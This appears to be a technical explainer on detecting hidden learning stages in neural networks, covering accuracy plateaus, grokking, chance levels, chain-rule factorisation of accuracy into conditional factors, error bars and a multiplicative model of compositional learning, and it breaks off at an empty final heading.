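# Detecting hidden stages of learning in neural networks that accuracy does not show

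## Why an accuracy curve can hide what a network has learned

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network answers a batch of examples, a formula measures how wrong the answers were, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the answers less wrong. Each such shift is a step, and one pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Researchers usually track training by plotting accuracy, the share of questions that the network answers correctly, against steps or epochs. Often the curve stays flat for a long stretch and then jumps, but the network is often learning during the flat stretch too.

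Suppose a network must name one of 108 objects, and each question displays eight of them, including the right answer. At the start of training, the network guesses among all 108 and is right about 0.9% of the time. Later it picks at random from the displayed eight and is right 12.5% of the time. By then it has learned to avoid 100 of the 107 wrong answers on every question, but 12.5% still looks like failure on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a small network on a task of this kind, a game of stones and potions called Alchemy. In one version of the task, accuracy stayed at 12.5% for many epochs.

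### The basic measures

During a training run, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints. Anyone can later compute any measure on these checkpoints, including measures nobody had thought of during the run. Researchers also measure accuracy separately on examples held out of training, because a network can score perfectly on its training examples just by memorising them.

An answer with several parts, such as the digits of a sum, is usually scored by exact match, which counts it as right only if every part is right. A continuous score gives partial credit instead. The most common one is the cross-entropy loss, which training usually minimizes. For a single question, it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1, ln 108 (about 4.68) when the probability is spread evenly over 108 objects, and ln 8 (about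 2.08) when it is spread evenly over eight. The narrowing from 108 objects to eight therefore removes more than half of the loss, although it moved accuracy by less than 12 percentage points.

These values are examples of a chance level, the value a measure takes when the model guesses uniformly among the options left open. The last few words matter, since the chance level changes as the network rules options out. This makes the height of a flat stretch informative. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, built a task in which a string of symbols was compatible with *K* different answers and a short extra code picked out the right one. Within a few hundred steps the loss fell to almost exactly ln *K*, and it stayed there for thousands more. Over values of *K* from 3 to 36, the ratio of the measured loss to ln *K* was 1.01, give or take 0.02. From the height alone one can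 tell that the network had learned which answers were possible and was ignoring the code. (It also follows that the loss is no cure for flat curves. It registered the narrowing and then went flat itself.)

The chance level is easy to get wrong. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks to add two numbers modulo 97, where sums wrap round to 0 at 97. They describe a held-out accuracy of about 19.9% as near chance, but with 97 possible answers, chance is about 1%. The network probably scored 19.9% because it begins by summing its internal codes for the two numbers, so it cannot distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. A fifth of all pairs were in the training set, so about a fifth of the held-out pairs were reversed versions of pairs it had already memorised.

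### Four ways in which accuracy hides learning

Accuracy can stay at zero while a network's answers improve. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small network to rearrange 16 symbols in a prescribed order. For part of the run, it produced the right symbols in the wrong order. If only a fully correct sequence counts, such an output scores zero, the same as noise. Accuracy can also miss progress on one-word answers, because it counts only the network's top choice. If the probability of the right answer climbs from 0.05 to 0.40 but some wrong answer stays slightly more likely the whole time, accuracy on that question remains at zero.

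Accuracy can also hide progress on sub-skills, the parts of a task that can be measured separately, when an answer counts as correct only if every part is right. Suppose an answer has 12 binary digits, and the network gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. At 50% accuracy per digit (guessing), the whole answer is right 0.02% of the time. At 80% per digit, it is right 7% of the time, at 90%, 28%, and at 99%, 89%. Most of the improvement in the digits therefore happens while whole-answer accuracy is still low, and steady progress on the digits looks like a late surge. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) reports that, for 12-digit blocks, accuracy on single digits was rising well before accuracy on whole blocks crossed its threshold. Near the crossing, whole-block accuracy was higher than the product of the digit accuracies,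 so the digits were not exactly independent, and errors tended to fall in the same blocks.

Averaging can also hide sudden learning. If a test has ten kinds of question and the network masters each in a single jump at a different time, average accuracy rises in ten small steps that, with a little noise, look like a smooth ramp. Averaging over runs can hide jumps in the same way. Researchers repeat a run with different seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights), and the results can differ widely. In one of Manir and Rupa's settings, three of five seeds reached 99% held-out accuracy between steps 22,000 and 34,000, a fourth reached it at step 212,000, and the fifth had not reached it when the run ended at step 400,000. For most of that time, the average of the five curves suggests a network that has half learned the task, although none of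 the five runs produced one.

Finally, accuracy cannot register internal structure that does not yet affect the answer. The last layer of a network turns its internal features into an output, and useful features can form before the last layer makes use of them. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) tested this on modular addition with a small network. The researchers took the network's features at successive moments of training and fitted a fresh last layer to them, with the training examples only. The refitted version reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) draws the same distinction, between a network that has acquired the relevant directions in its internal space and a predictor that already uses them effectively, and concludes that loss alone can miss substantial progress of this sort. (One should be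 a little careful here. The 90% belongs to the features plus the refit, and the network's own answers at that moment really were worse.)

These mechanisms can operate together. For the 108 objects, the score multiplies two sub-skills, limiting the answer to the eight and choosing correctly among them. It also gives no credit for a wrong answer among the eight.

### Plateaus, stages and grokking

A plateau is a stretch of training in which accuracy or loss hardly changes. Counting plateaus requires a numerical threshold. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) counts a stretch as a plateau if the smoothed loss stays within 3% of a constant guesser's loss for at least 50 steps and accuracy exceeds the frequency of the most common answer by at most five percentage points. A constant guesser gives the same probabilities for every input. This rule works for a network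 that has learned nothing from its inputs, but it would miss the plateau at 12.5%, where the loss is less than half that of a constant guesser. The right threshold therefore depends on which plateau you want to detect.

A stage is a period of training in which the network learns one part of the task, whether or not accuracy shows it. Saha and colleagues define the word more narrowly, as an interval in which overall accuracy rises and then levels off. Their definition is easy to apply to a plot, but it cannot identify the stages this report is about, which accuracy does not show.

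Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known long plateau in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network that language models are built on) with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of arithmetic. In their most striking run, the operation was division modulo 97. The network trained on half of the table and saw each number only as a bare symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the held-out half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it started to fall for good. Someone watching that loss would have concluded that the network was getting worse, and would have had good conventional reasons to stop training it.

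Power and colleagues gave the name grokking to learning in which a network fits its training data early but generalises to new data only much later. Grokking depends heavily on the amount of training data. They typically saw it when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise within the allotted steps. With larger training sets, the accuracy curves for training and new data stayed closer together. On another of their tables, when the training set held 25 to 30% of the entries, reducing it by one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%.

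Later work found grokking in other settings. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression, which are statistical methods rather than neural networks.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how, in networks trained on modular arithmetic, a mechanism for the general solution grows gradually throughout the accuracy plateau. Researchers follow this growth with a progress measure, a quantity that changes before accuracy or loss does and tracks movement towards the final solution. They typically work out the finished mechanism first, then compute the measure on earlier checkpoints.

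Not every late jump in performance is grokking, which requires a gap between performance on training data and on new data. Gopalani and Hu drew new examples at every step, so their networks had no fixed set to memorise and the training and test curves practically coincided. The networks still plateaued and then improved suddenly.

### Training time and model scale

In all the curves so far, the horizontal axis is time within one training run, and each point is the same network at a different moment. Other plots look very similar but have model size or compute, the total amount of arithmetic used in training, on the horizontal axis. Each point in these plots is a separate model at the end of its own training.

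The term emergent ability belongs to this second family. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. One of its examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until the model with 13 billion weights scored clearly above chance. In Google's LaMDA family, the rise came at 68 billion weights.

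Jumps during training and jumps across scale are easy to confuse, partly because both kinds of plot show a flat line followed by a steep one, and partly because compute also accumulates within a single run, so "more compute" can mean a longer run or a bigger model. But a jump on one axis does not establish a jump on the other. A plateau across scale means that each of the smaller models finished training near chance. The larger model could have acquired the ability suddenly or gradually during its own run, and only its checkpoints can show which. Power and colleagues trained a network of fixed size, so its jump is not evidence about what a bigger network would do.

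Jumps during training and jumps with model size might be connected. If larger models leave a plateau after fewer steps, and all the models in a plot train for about the same number of steps, the small ones will finish on the plateau and the large ones beyond it, so the plot will show a jump with model size. Testing this hypothesis in each case requires data across both training steps and model sizes.

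### What hidden stages are good for

The most immediate use for a measure of hidden progress is deciding when to stop a run. Someone who stopped Manir and Rupa's five runs at step 100,000 would have counted two failures, but one of those two succeeded 112,000 steps later. Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to which of the two should get more computing time, and a measure that changes during the plateau could be a better one.

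Identifying hidden stages also helps diagnose a failed run. In one version of the Alchemy task, Saha and colleagues found that every run completed the first two stages, but only about 7% completed the third. The failed runs therefore lacked one identifiable sub-skill, so attempts to fix them can focus on it.

In language models, a flat accuracy curve can make it hard to predict whether an ability will appear with more scale. Wei and colleagues describe a test called Word in Context, on which the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, a later Google model with the same general design, scored above chance once it was scaled to 540 billion weights. The flat results across several models had suggested a limit of the design, but further scaling overcame it.

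A continuous score might have given some warning in cases like this. On six other tasks with an apparent jump, Wei and colleagues found that cross-entropy loss was already improving among small models whose accuracy or exact match remained near chance. However, they could not use the improving loss to predict the scale at which accuracy would start to rise. Researchers dispute how much of the jump is due to the scoring rule. Wei and colleagues consider the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because similar jumps occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

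## Splitting accuracy into a chain of conditional events

A falling loss is a sign that a network is learning something, but it doesn't show what. When the right answer has to meet a series of increasingly strict conditions, you can often find out by counting the predictions that meet each one. By the chain rule of probability, accuracy is the product of the probabilities of meeting each condition given that the earlier ones are met, and you can plot each probability as a separate curve.

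### The procedure

Take the Alchemy game again, in which a network picks one of 108 stones and eight of them appear in the question. In one version, Saha and colleagues withheld the effects of one pair of potions. This divides the eight stones into two halves of four, and the right answer always lies in the half that does not contain the stone the question starts from. A right answer therefore always meets three conditions:

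- A: the prediction is one of the eight stones in the question.
- B: the prediction is in the correct half.
- C: the prediction is exactly right.

Any prediction that meets C also meets B, and any that meets B also meets A, so the events are nested (C ⊂ B ⊂ A). Writing this list is the first step, and the only one that takes much thought. The second step is to run every checkpoint on the same held-out questions and count how many predictions fall in each event.

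The third step is to divide each count by the one before it. P[A] is the share of all predictions that fall in A. P[B|A], "the probability of B given A", is the share of those in A that also fall in B. P[C|A∩B] is the share of those in both A and B that are exactly right. (With nested events, A∩B is the same as B.) Each share is a factor, because the three multiply to accuracy:

P[C] = P[A] × P[B|A] × P[C|A∩B]

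If *n* is the number of predictions, the right-hand side is (*n*_A/*n*) × (*n*_B/*n*_A) × (*n*_C/*n*_B). Everything cancels except *n*_C/*n*, which is accuracy. The identity holds regardless of how the network works.

The last step is to plot each factor against training time, with its chance level as a horizontal line. The table shows invented example counts for three checkpoints, each with 1,000 predictions.

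| Checkpoint | In A | In B | Right | P[A] | P[B given A] | P[C given A∩B] | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 74 | 37 | 9 | 0.074 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.009 |
| Plateau | 960 | 480 | 120 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Later | 990 | 495 | 396 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.396 |
| Chance level | | | | 0.074 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.009 |

In the plateau row, 960 of the 1,000 predictions fall in A, 480 fall in B and 120 are correct, so accuracy is 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.12. Many different patterns of error could give 12% accuracy, but the factors show that the network nearly always predicts one of the eight stones and otherwise does no better than guessing, both between the halves and within the correct half. In the later row, the network does well within the correct half, but its choice of half is still random.

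### Chance levels

A factor of 0.5 is a good result if its chance level is 0.25, but no better than guessing if its chance level is 0.5. For nested sets, the chance level is the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one, which here gives 8/108, 4/8 and 1/4.

These sizes can change between versions of a task even when the condition keeps its name. In another version of Alchemy, the network has to work out the effect of several potions in a row, and the middle condition is that the predicted stone is reachable in that number of steps. Saha and colleagues note that three of the eight stones are reachable in two or four steps, and four in three or five steps. The chance level is therefore 37.5% for questions with two or four steps and 50% for questions with three or five. A factor of 0.45 would be above chance for the first kind and below it for the second, so a test that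 mixed them would need a chance level weighted by the number of questions of each kind.

To compare factors with different chance levels, you can rescale them. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports chance-normalised accuracy alongside raw accuracy. Its figures fit the formula (*f* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *f* is the measured value and *c* the chance level, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. A factor of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the chance level is 0.5 and 0.47 if it is 0.25. The rescaled factors no longer multiply to accuracy, so they are better suited to a second plot than to the first.

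Chance levels assume that the network spreads its guesses evenly over the remaining options. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes a model that does this almost exactly for certain slots early in training, spreading its probability almost evenly over all the valid candidates while it learns to infer the rules of small algebraic systems from examples. But this assumption needs checking, because a very simple learned rule can shift the baseline. Suppose the network has learned only that a potion always changes the stone, so it never answers with the stone it started from. Seven stones remain, four of them in the correct half, so the middle factor rises to 4/7, or 57%. On a plot, that rise would look like the first sign of learning about the halves.

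Factors can also fall below chance. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed Pythia, a family of small language models with public checkpoints, on sentences that mention two people and should end with the name of the one who receives something. It used a forced choice, a conditional measure that compares only the probabilities the model gives the two names, so chance is 0.5. In the model with 160 million weights, the score started near chance, fell to 0.317, and later rose almost to its maximum. Meanwhile, the loss on ordinary text fell without interruption, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Guessing cannot produce a score so far below 0.5, which requires a systematic preference for the wrong name. A dip like this can therefore also be evidence of learning, although what the model has learned at that point lowers this score.

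### Sampling error

Each factor *f* is a proportion, so its standard error, the typical error due to the choice of questions, is √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for tests that score answers as right or wrong. Here *n* is the number of predictions that met the previous conditions, not the number of questions in the test. At the plateau checkpoint, the standard errors are small enough for most purposes: 0.006 for P[A] (1,000 predictions), 0.016 for P[B|A] (960) and 0.020 for P[C|A∩B] (480).

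The estimate is much less precise at the start of training. Only 37 predictions reach B, and nine of those are right, so the last factor is 0.24 with a standard error of 0.07. The 95% Wilson interval, which is more reliable for proportions in small samples than the usual formula, runs from about 0.13 to 0.40. That range is consistent with guessing among four stones, guessing among three, or a fair amount of real skill. At the plateau, where 480 predictions are in B, the interval is only 0.21 to 0.29.

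The more common method, taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, is unreliable with so few cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests. The method fails when the predictions are all right or all wrong. If none of the 37 predictions were right, the estimated standard error would be zero, as if we knew for certain that the factor was 0, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 0 to 0.09. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which assumes at the start that every value of the proportion is equally likely and takes the middle 95% of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right)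 and 1 + (number wrong).

You can also calculate how many questions the test needs from the precision you want. To measure a last factor of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.03, you need about 208 predictions in B. An untrained network puts 4 in 108 of its predictions there, so the test would need around 5,600 questions. It may be more sensible to start the curve for the last factor at the first checkpoint with enough predictions in B.

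All of this assumes that the questions are independent. If many questions concern the same eight stones, a network that has misunderstood those stones will tend to get all those questions wrong, so 480 predictions carry less information than 480 independent ones would. Miller describes a correction for correlated errors within each group of questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. But the correction needs a good number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly had the right coverage at every test size.

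Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so one can compare checkpoints question by question, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty. Miller recommends this for comparing two models. The method applies directly to P[A] but works less well for the later factors, because the predictions that reach B at one checkpoint may belong to different questions from those that reach B at the next.

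### Assigning a gain to the factors

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes it possible to divide a rise in accuracy among the factors. Between two checkpoints,

ln(new accuracy / old accuracy) = the sum of ln(new factor / old factor) over all the factors.

Accuracy grows from 0.12 at the plateau checkpoint to 0.396 at the later one in the table, a ratio of 3.3, whose logarithm is 1.19. The first factor contributes ln(0.99/0.96) = 0.03, the second contributes nothing, and the third contributes ln(0.80/0.25) = 1.16, so about 97% of the gain in log accuracy comes from choosing within the correct half. From the start to the plateau, the first factor accounts for 2.56 of the total 2.59.

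The main advantage of these shares over dividing up percentage points directly is that they do not depend on the order in which one considers the factors. But they measure proportional growth, so the step from 0.9% to 12% counts for more than twice as much as the step from 12% to 39.6%, although the second is larger in percentage points. If a factor falls while accuracy rises, its share is negative and the other shares add up to more than 100%. The shares cannot be calculated if a factor is zero at either checkpoint. Small shares from early checkpoints are also unreliable. For example, the last factor contributes 0.03 to the first gain, but the standard error of that contribution is about 0.3 because there were only nine right answers at the start.

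### The same split for the loss

One can split the probability that the network gives to the right answer in the same way. Let *p*(A) be the total probability that the network puts on the eight stones, *p*(B) the total on the four in the correct half, and *p*(*y*) the probability of the right answer. Then *p*(*y*) = *p*(A) × *p*(B)/*p*(A) × *p*(*y*)/*p*(B), and taking negative logarithms gives

−ln *p*(*y*) = −ln *p*(A) − ln[*p*(B)/*p*(A)] − ln[*p*(*y*)/*p*(B)].

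The left-hand side is the cross-entropy loss on that question. A network that guesses uniformly over all 108 stones has a loss of ln(108/8) + ln(8/4) + ln 4 = 2.60 + 0.69 + 1.39 = 4.68 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Learning to stay within the eight removes the first term.

This version has some practical advantages. The split is exact for every single question, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the three average terms add up exactly to the average loss. Every question also contributes to every term, even if the network's top choice falls outside A. In the Pythia example, the two names at the lowest point had average probabilities of 0.024 and 0.012, and on average they ranked 15th and 29th in the model's vocabulary. Hardly any of the model's top choices would have been either name, so a count of predictions would have had almost nothing to work with, whereas the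 probabilities could still be compared. (They also show how little of the model's behaviour the forced choice describes, since over 96% of the probability lay elsewhere.)

A split would also make it safer to interpret a plateau by its height. Sahasrabudhe's plateau at ln *K* most naturally means that the loss term for staying within the *K* candidate answers had reached zero, while the term for choosing among them had not changed. But a network could produce the same total by putting some probability outside the candidates and guessing slightly better among them. Measuring the two terms separately would distinguish these cases.

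For language models, the idea is most often applied to multiple-choice tests, where the probability of the right option equals the total probability on all the listed options multiplied by the right option's share of that total. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale*, examined both quantities question by question in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, the log-probability of the right option had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute on roughly 90% of questions. The right option's share among the listed options correlated that strongly on only 40%. They explain that the share also depends on how much probability the model gives to a few specific wrong options, which fluctuates as models grow. Much of the smooth improvement therefore seems to come from the rise in total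 probability on the listed options. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) separates the same two quantities to study prompts. Listing the options in the prompt can make a model more likely to use their exact wording without making it better at choosing among them.

The factors of accuracy and the terms of the loss need not agree. Suppose a network gives each of the eight stones a probability of 0.06 and each of the other hundred 0.0052. Its top choice is always one of the eight, so P[A] is 1 and that condition looks fully learned. But the eight together have only 0.48 of the probability, so the first term of the loss is still 0.73 nats. P[A] measures how often the top choice is one of the eight, while the loss term depends on their total probability, and a plot should make clear which it shows.

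### Conditions of validity

The product equals accuracy only if every right answer meets every condition. Suppose a mistake in preparing the data leaves some right answers outside B. Of 1,000 predictions, 700 are right and 650 fall in B, but only 630 are both right and in B. The product is then 650/1,000 × 630/650 = 0.63, although accuracy is 0.70. Dividing the successive counts instead gives 700/650, or about 1.08, for the last factor. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this result shows that the events are not nested.

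When C implies both A and B but neither A nor B implies the other, the chain rule still holds, but its factors depend on the order of the events. Let A be "the colour is right" and B be "the size is right", and suppose that of 1,000 predictions, 600 are in A, 500 are in B and 400 are in both. With colour first, the factors are 0.6 for colour and 0.67 for size. With size first, they are 0.5 for size and 0.8 for colour. Size therefore looks easier than colour in the first order and harder in the second, although the predictions are the same. Parts like these need a different treatment from a chain.

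The researcher must also define the events from the question and its right answer alone, before seeing the curves. If someone notices that the network favours certain stones at epoch 200 and defines B as those stones plus the answer, P[B|A] will be high at epoch 200 whatever the network has learned. Trying many definitions and keeping the one with the most striking curve has a similar effect. If 20 useless definitions each have an independent 5% chance of giving an apparently significant jump, the probability that at least one does is 64%. Looking at curves is still a good way to get ideas, provided that the researcher then tests the chosen definition on new questions and new runs.

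Every factor has to come from the same predictions. This is easy to get wrong with language models, which can either sample an answer according to its probability or always give the most likely one, depending on a setting called temperature. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which the probability of the right answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. Sampled answers are right 2/3 of the time on average, and most-likely answers 3/4 of the time. If P[A] comes from sampled answers and P[C|A∩B] from most-likely answers, the product of the factors generally won't equal the accuracy of either method. The same problem arises when some factors come from training questions and others from held-out ones, or when they come from two neighbouring checkpoints.

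Each conditioning set needs enough cases, as the 37 predictions showed, but size alone is not enough, because the kinds of cases in the set can also change. For example, suppose half of the questions are easy. Early on, the network reaches B only on easy questions, and it picks the right stone in 80% of those cases. Later it reaches B on every question and is right on 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. The last factor drops from 0.8 to 0.6, although the network has not become worse at anything. When a late factor falls as an earlier one rises, it is worth recomputing the late factor on only the questions where the network reached B at both checkpoints.

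Finally, the chance level must match the questions in the test. In the Alchemy version with several potions, a network that is guessing scores 37.5% on two-step questions. Someone who took chance to be 50% might conclude that the network was avoiding the reachable stones, when in fact it had learned nothing about them.

### Averaged factors

Within each run, the product of the factors equals the accuracy, but the product of the factors' averages across runs generally does not equal the average accuracy. For example, two factors might be 1 and 0.2 in one run and 0.2 and 1 in another. Both runs have an accuracy of 0.2, but each factor averages 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Differences between seeds can easily produce a smaller discrepancy of this kind if one run learns the conditions in a different order or much later than the others.

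One solution is to add up the counts before dividing. With 1,000 predictions per run, 1,200 of the 2,000 predictions meet the first condition and 400 are right, so the pooled factors are 0.6 and 0.33, which multiply to 0.2. Geometric means also work because averages of logarithms add up, as with the loss. Each factor then averages √0.2, or 0.45, and the product is again 0.2. But both methods fix only the arithmetic. Pooled factors of 0.6 and 0.33 suggest a network that has partly learned two sub-skills, whereas each actual network had mastered one and was poor at the other. It is better to plot every run separately and use any average only as a visual guide.

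### Many factorisations fit the same accuracy

The factorisation is exact for any set B that contains the right answer and lies within A, even if B is not a sensible choice. Engineers have relied on this for years to save computation in language models. *Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs* (2016) describes assigning every word in the vocabulary to a class and computing the probability of a word as the probability of its class times the probability of the word within that class. *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models* (2015) compares classes based on word frequency, on similarity between words, and on random assignment. Some classes may work better in practice, but the product is a valid probability for all of them, including the random ones.

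A random set can produce what looks like a stage. For each Alchemy question, let B be the right answer plus three stones drawn at random from the other seven. Suppose the network always picks one of the eight stones and spreads its errors evenly. At an accuracy of 12.5%, the factors for this set are 0.5 and 0.25, exactly at chance. At an accuracy of 40%, they are 0.66 and 0.61. Both are now well above chance, even though there is no sub-skill of "recognising the random four" to learn. The middle factor, P[B|A], rises because every right answer also counts as a success for B, so it can never be lower than P[C|A]. A factor is therefore informative only if it rises earlier or further than it would for random sets of the same size.

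Two sensible choices of sets can also give different factors for the same predictions. At the later checkpoint in the table, 990 predictions fall in A, 495 fall in the correct half, and 396 are right. We could replace the correct half with the three stones that are one potion away from the starting stone, which are always the right answer and two stones in the wrong half. If all 495 predictions in the wrong half are for those two stones, 891 predictions fall in the new set. The factors are then 0.99, 0.90 and 0.44, with chance levels of 0.074, 0.375 and 0.33, and their product is still 0.396.

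With the first set, the network appears to choose well within the correct half but to pick the half at chance. With the second, it appears to identify the neighbouring stones almost perfectly but to have only begun to choose correctly among them. Both descriptions are true of the same predictions. Saha and colleagues faced a similar choice in their own results and used ablations, removing part of the input to see which predictions depended on it. In another version of the task, they also tried inserting a set of six stones between the eight and the four, which splits one factor with a chance level of 4/8 into two with chance levels of 6/8 and 4/6. More sets can be inserted as long as any remain between A and C, and the product of the factors will always match the accuracy. This match is a useful check on the counting, but it is not evidence that the network solves the task through the chosen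 conditions.

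## Scoring parts that do not form a chain

The digits of a sum don't form a chain in which meeting a stricter condition implies meeting every looser one, because a network can get the units right and the hundreds wrong, or the reverse. You can still plot an accuracy curve for each digit, but these curves don't show whether the errors fall in the same answers, which also affects accuracy on whole answers.

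### From digit accuracy to whole-answer accuracy

Suppose a network gives 1,000 three-digit answers and gets each digit right 80% of the time. Each digit is then wrong in 200 answers. If those are the same 200 answers for all three digits, the other 800 are fully right. If no answer contains more than one error, 600 answers have one error each and only 400 are right. If the errors are independent, about 51% of the answers are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

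| How the errors fall | No errors | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same answers | 800 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Independently | 512 | 384 | 96 | 8 |
| Never together | 400 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

In general, whole-answer accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy of the worst digit or fall below 1 minus the sum of the digits' error rates (or zero, if that sum exceeds 1). These bounds are wide for most of training. With 12 digits at 90% accuracy each, whole-answer accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 90%. At 99% each, it is between 88% and 99%. Counting the errors per answer at every checkpoint, as in the table, is therefore worthwhile, and it takes no extra runs of the network.

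Digit errors are often not independent, because some questions are harder than others. For example, a model might get every digit right on the easy half of the questions, and each digit right 60% of the time, independently of the others, on the hard half. Each digit is again right 80% of the time overall, but whole-answer accuracy is (1 + 0.6³)/2, or 61%. This is higher than the 51% expected if all digit errors were independent, only because the errors are concentrated in the hard questions. Such differences in difficulty may also explain why whole-block accuracy in the 12-digit parity experiment exceeded the product of the digit accuracies.

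### When token probabilities multiply exactly

A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a unit of text, here a digit), and the probabilities for each token depend on the question and on the tokens before it. For a three-digit answer with digits *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, the probability that the model writes the whole of it is

*p*(*y*₁) × *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) × *p*(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂).

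This product is exact for every such model, even if the digits are not independent, as long as each factor is computed with the correct earlier digits in place. The events "first digit right", "first two right" and "all three right" are nested, so they form a chain.

Multiplying the digits' accuracies fails to give the accuracy of the whole answer if they are measured on the model's own output, where some digits follow a mistake. Suppose a model gets the first digit right 80% of the time, always gets the second right after a correct first digit, and never gets it right after a wrong one. Each digit has an accuracy of 80%, so the product is 64%, but 80% of the two-digit answers are right. The product also fails if one averages each factor over the questions before multiplying, as it does with averages over runs.

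Even the exact product gives only the probability of *sampling* the right answer. If each of three factors is 0.6, a model writes the right answer 22% of the time when it samples, but every time when it always picks the most likely token. When several forms of an answer count as right, such as 7 and 007, the probability of being right is the sum of their probabilities.

People sometimes replace the factors with a single error rate *e* per token and conclude that a model gets *n* tokens right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, the model would get a thousand tokens right about once in 23,000 attempts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that errors are independent and argues that reliability over long outputs depends on a few decision points. If only 20 of the thousand tokens had a 1% risk of error and the rest had none, the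 model would succeed 82% of the time.

### A model of independent parts

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, gave an early account of how a model that learns the parts of a task gradually can improve late and steeply on the whole task. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to draw circles or triangles, large or small, red or blue. The training images included no small blue triangles. To score the model's attempts to draw one, they used three classifiers to estimate the probabilities that the shape, size and colour were right, then multiplied these probabilities. The product jumped late in training, while a score that added the probabilities rose smoothly.

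Rough shapes and sizes appeared by about epoch 4, but the model did not draw small blue triangles until around epoch 40. Colour stayed poor until the final stage of training, which kept the product low however good the shape and size were. Much of the late jump in the product therefore came from the improvement in colour.

To explain such curves, Okawa and colleagues proposed a simple formula. At each step, the network picks up each missing part with probability *p*. After *t* steps it has any given part with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ, and it has all *n* parts with probability

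(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

| Step | 1 part | 5 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% | 24% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 97% | 94% |

At step 100, the network already has 63% of the parts on average, but a task that needs ten of them looks hopeless. Solving for *t* gives the time at which the probability reaches a threshold *P*\*:

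*t*\* = ln(1 − *P*\*^(1/*n*)) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up to a whole step.

For a threshold of 50%, this is about 69 steps for one part, 269 for ten and 495 for a hundred. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts, so a task with ten times as many parts takes less than ten times as long.

The formula explains why the rise comes late better than it explains why the rise is steep. One part goes from 10% to 90% in about 220 steps, and ten parts take about 300. The rise for ten parts is faster only relative to the time already passed, since *t* has to grow about threefold, compared with 22-fold for one part. This makes the rise look very abrupt on a logarithmic time axis, which many training plots use. The percentages are probabilities over many runs. In a single run of this model, each part is learned all at once, and the whole ability appears when the last part is learned.

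Okawa and colleagues state two assumptions: that the network learns the parts independently and that it never forgets one. The formula also requires that every part have the same constant *p* and that the network can combine the parts as soon as it has learned them all. The network's slow learning of colour in their experiment conflicts with the equal *p*. Later experiments also cast doubt on the other assumptions.

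### The Domino effect

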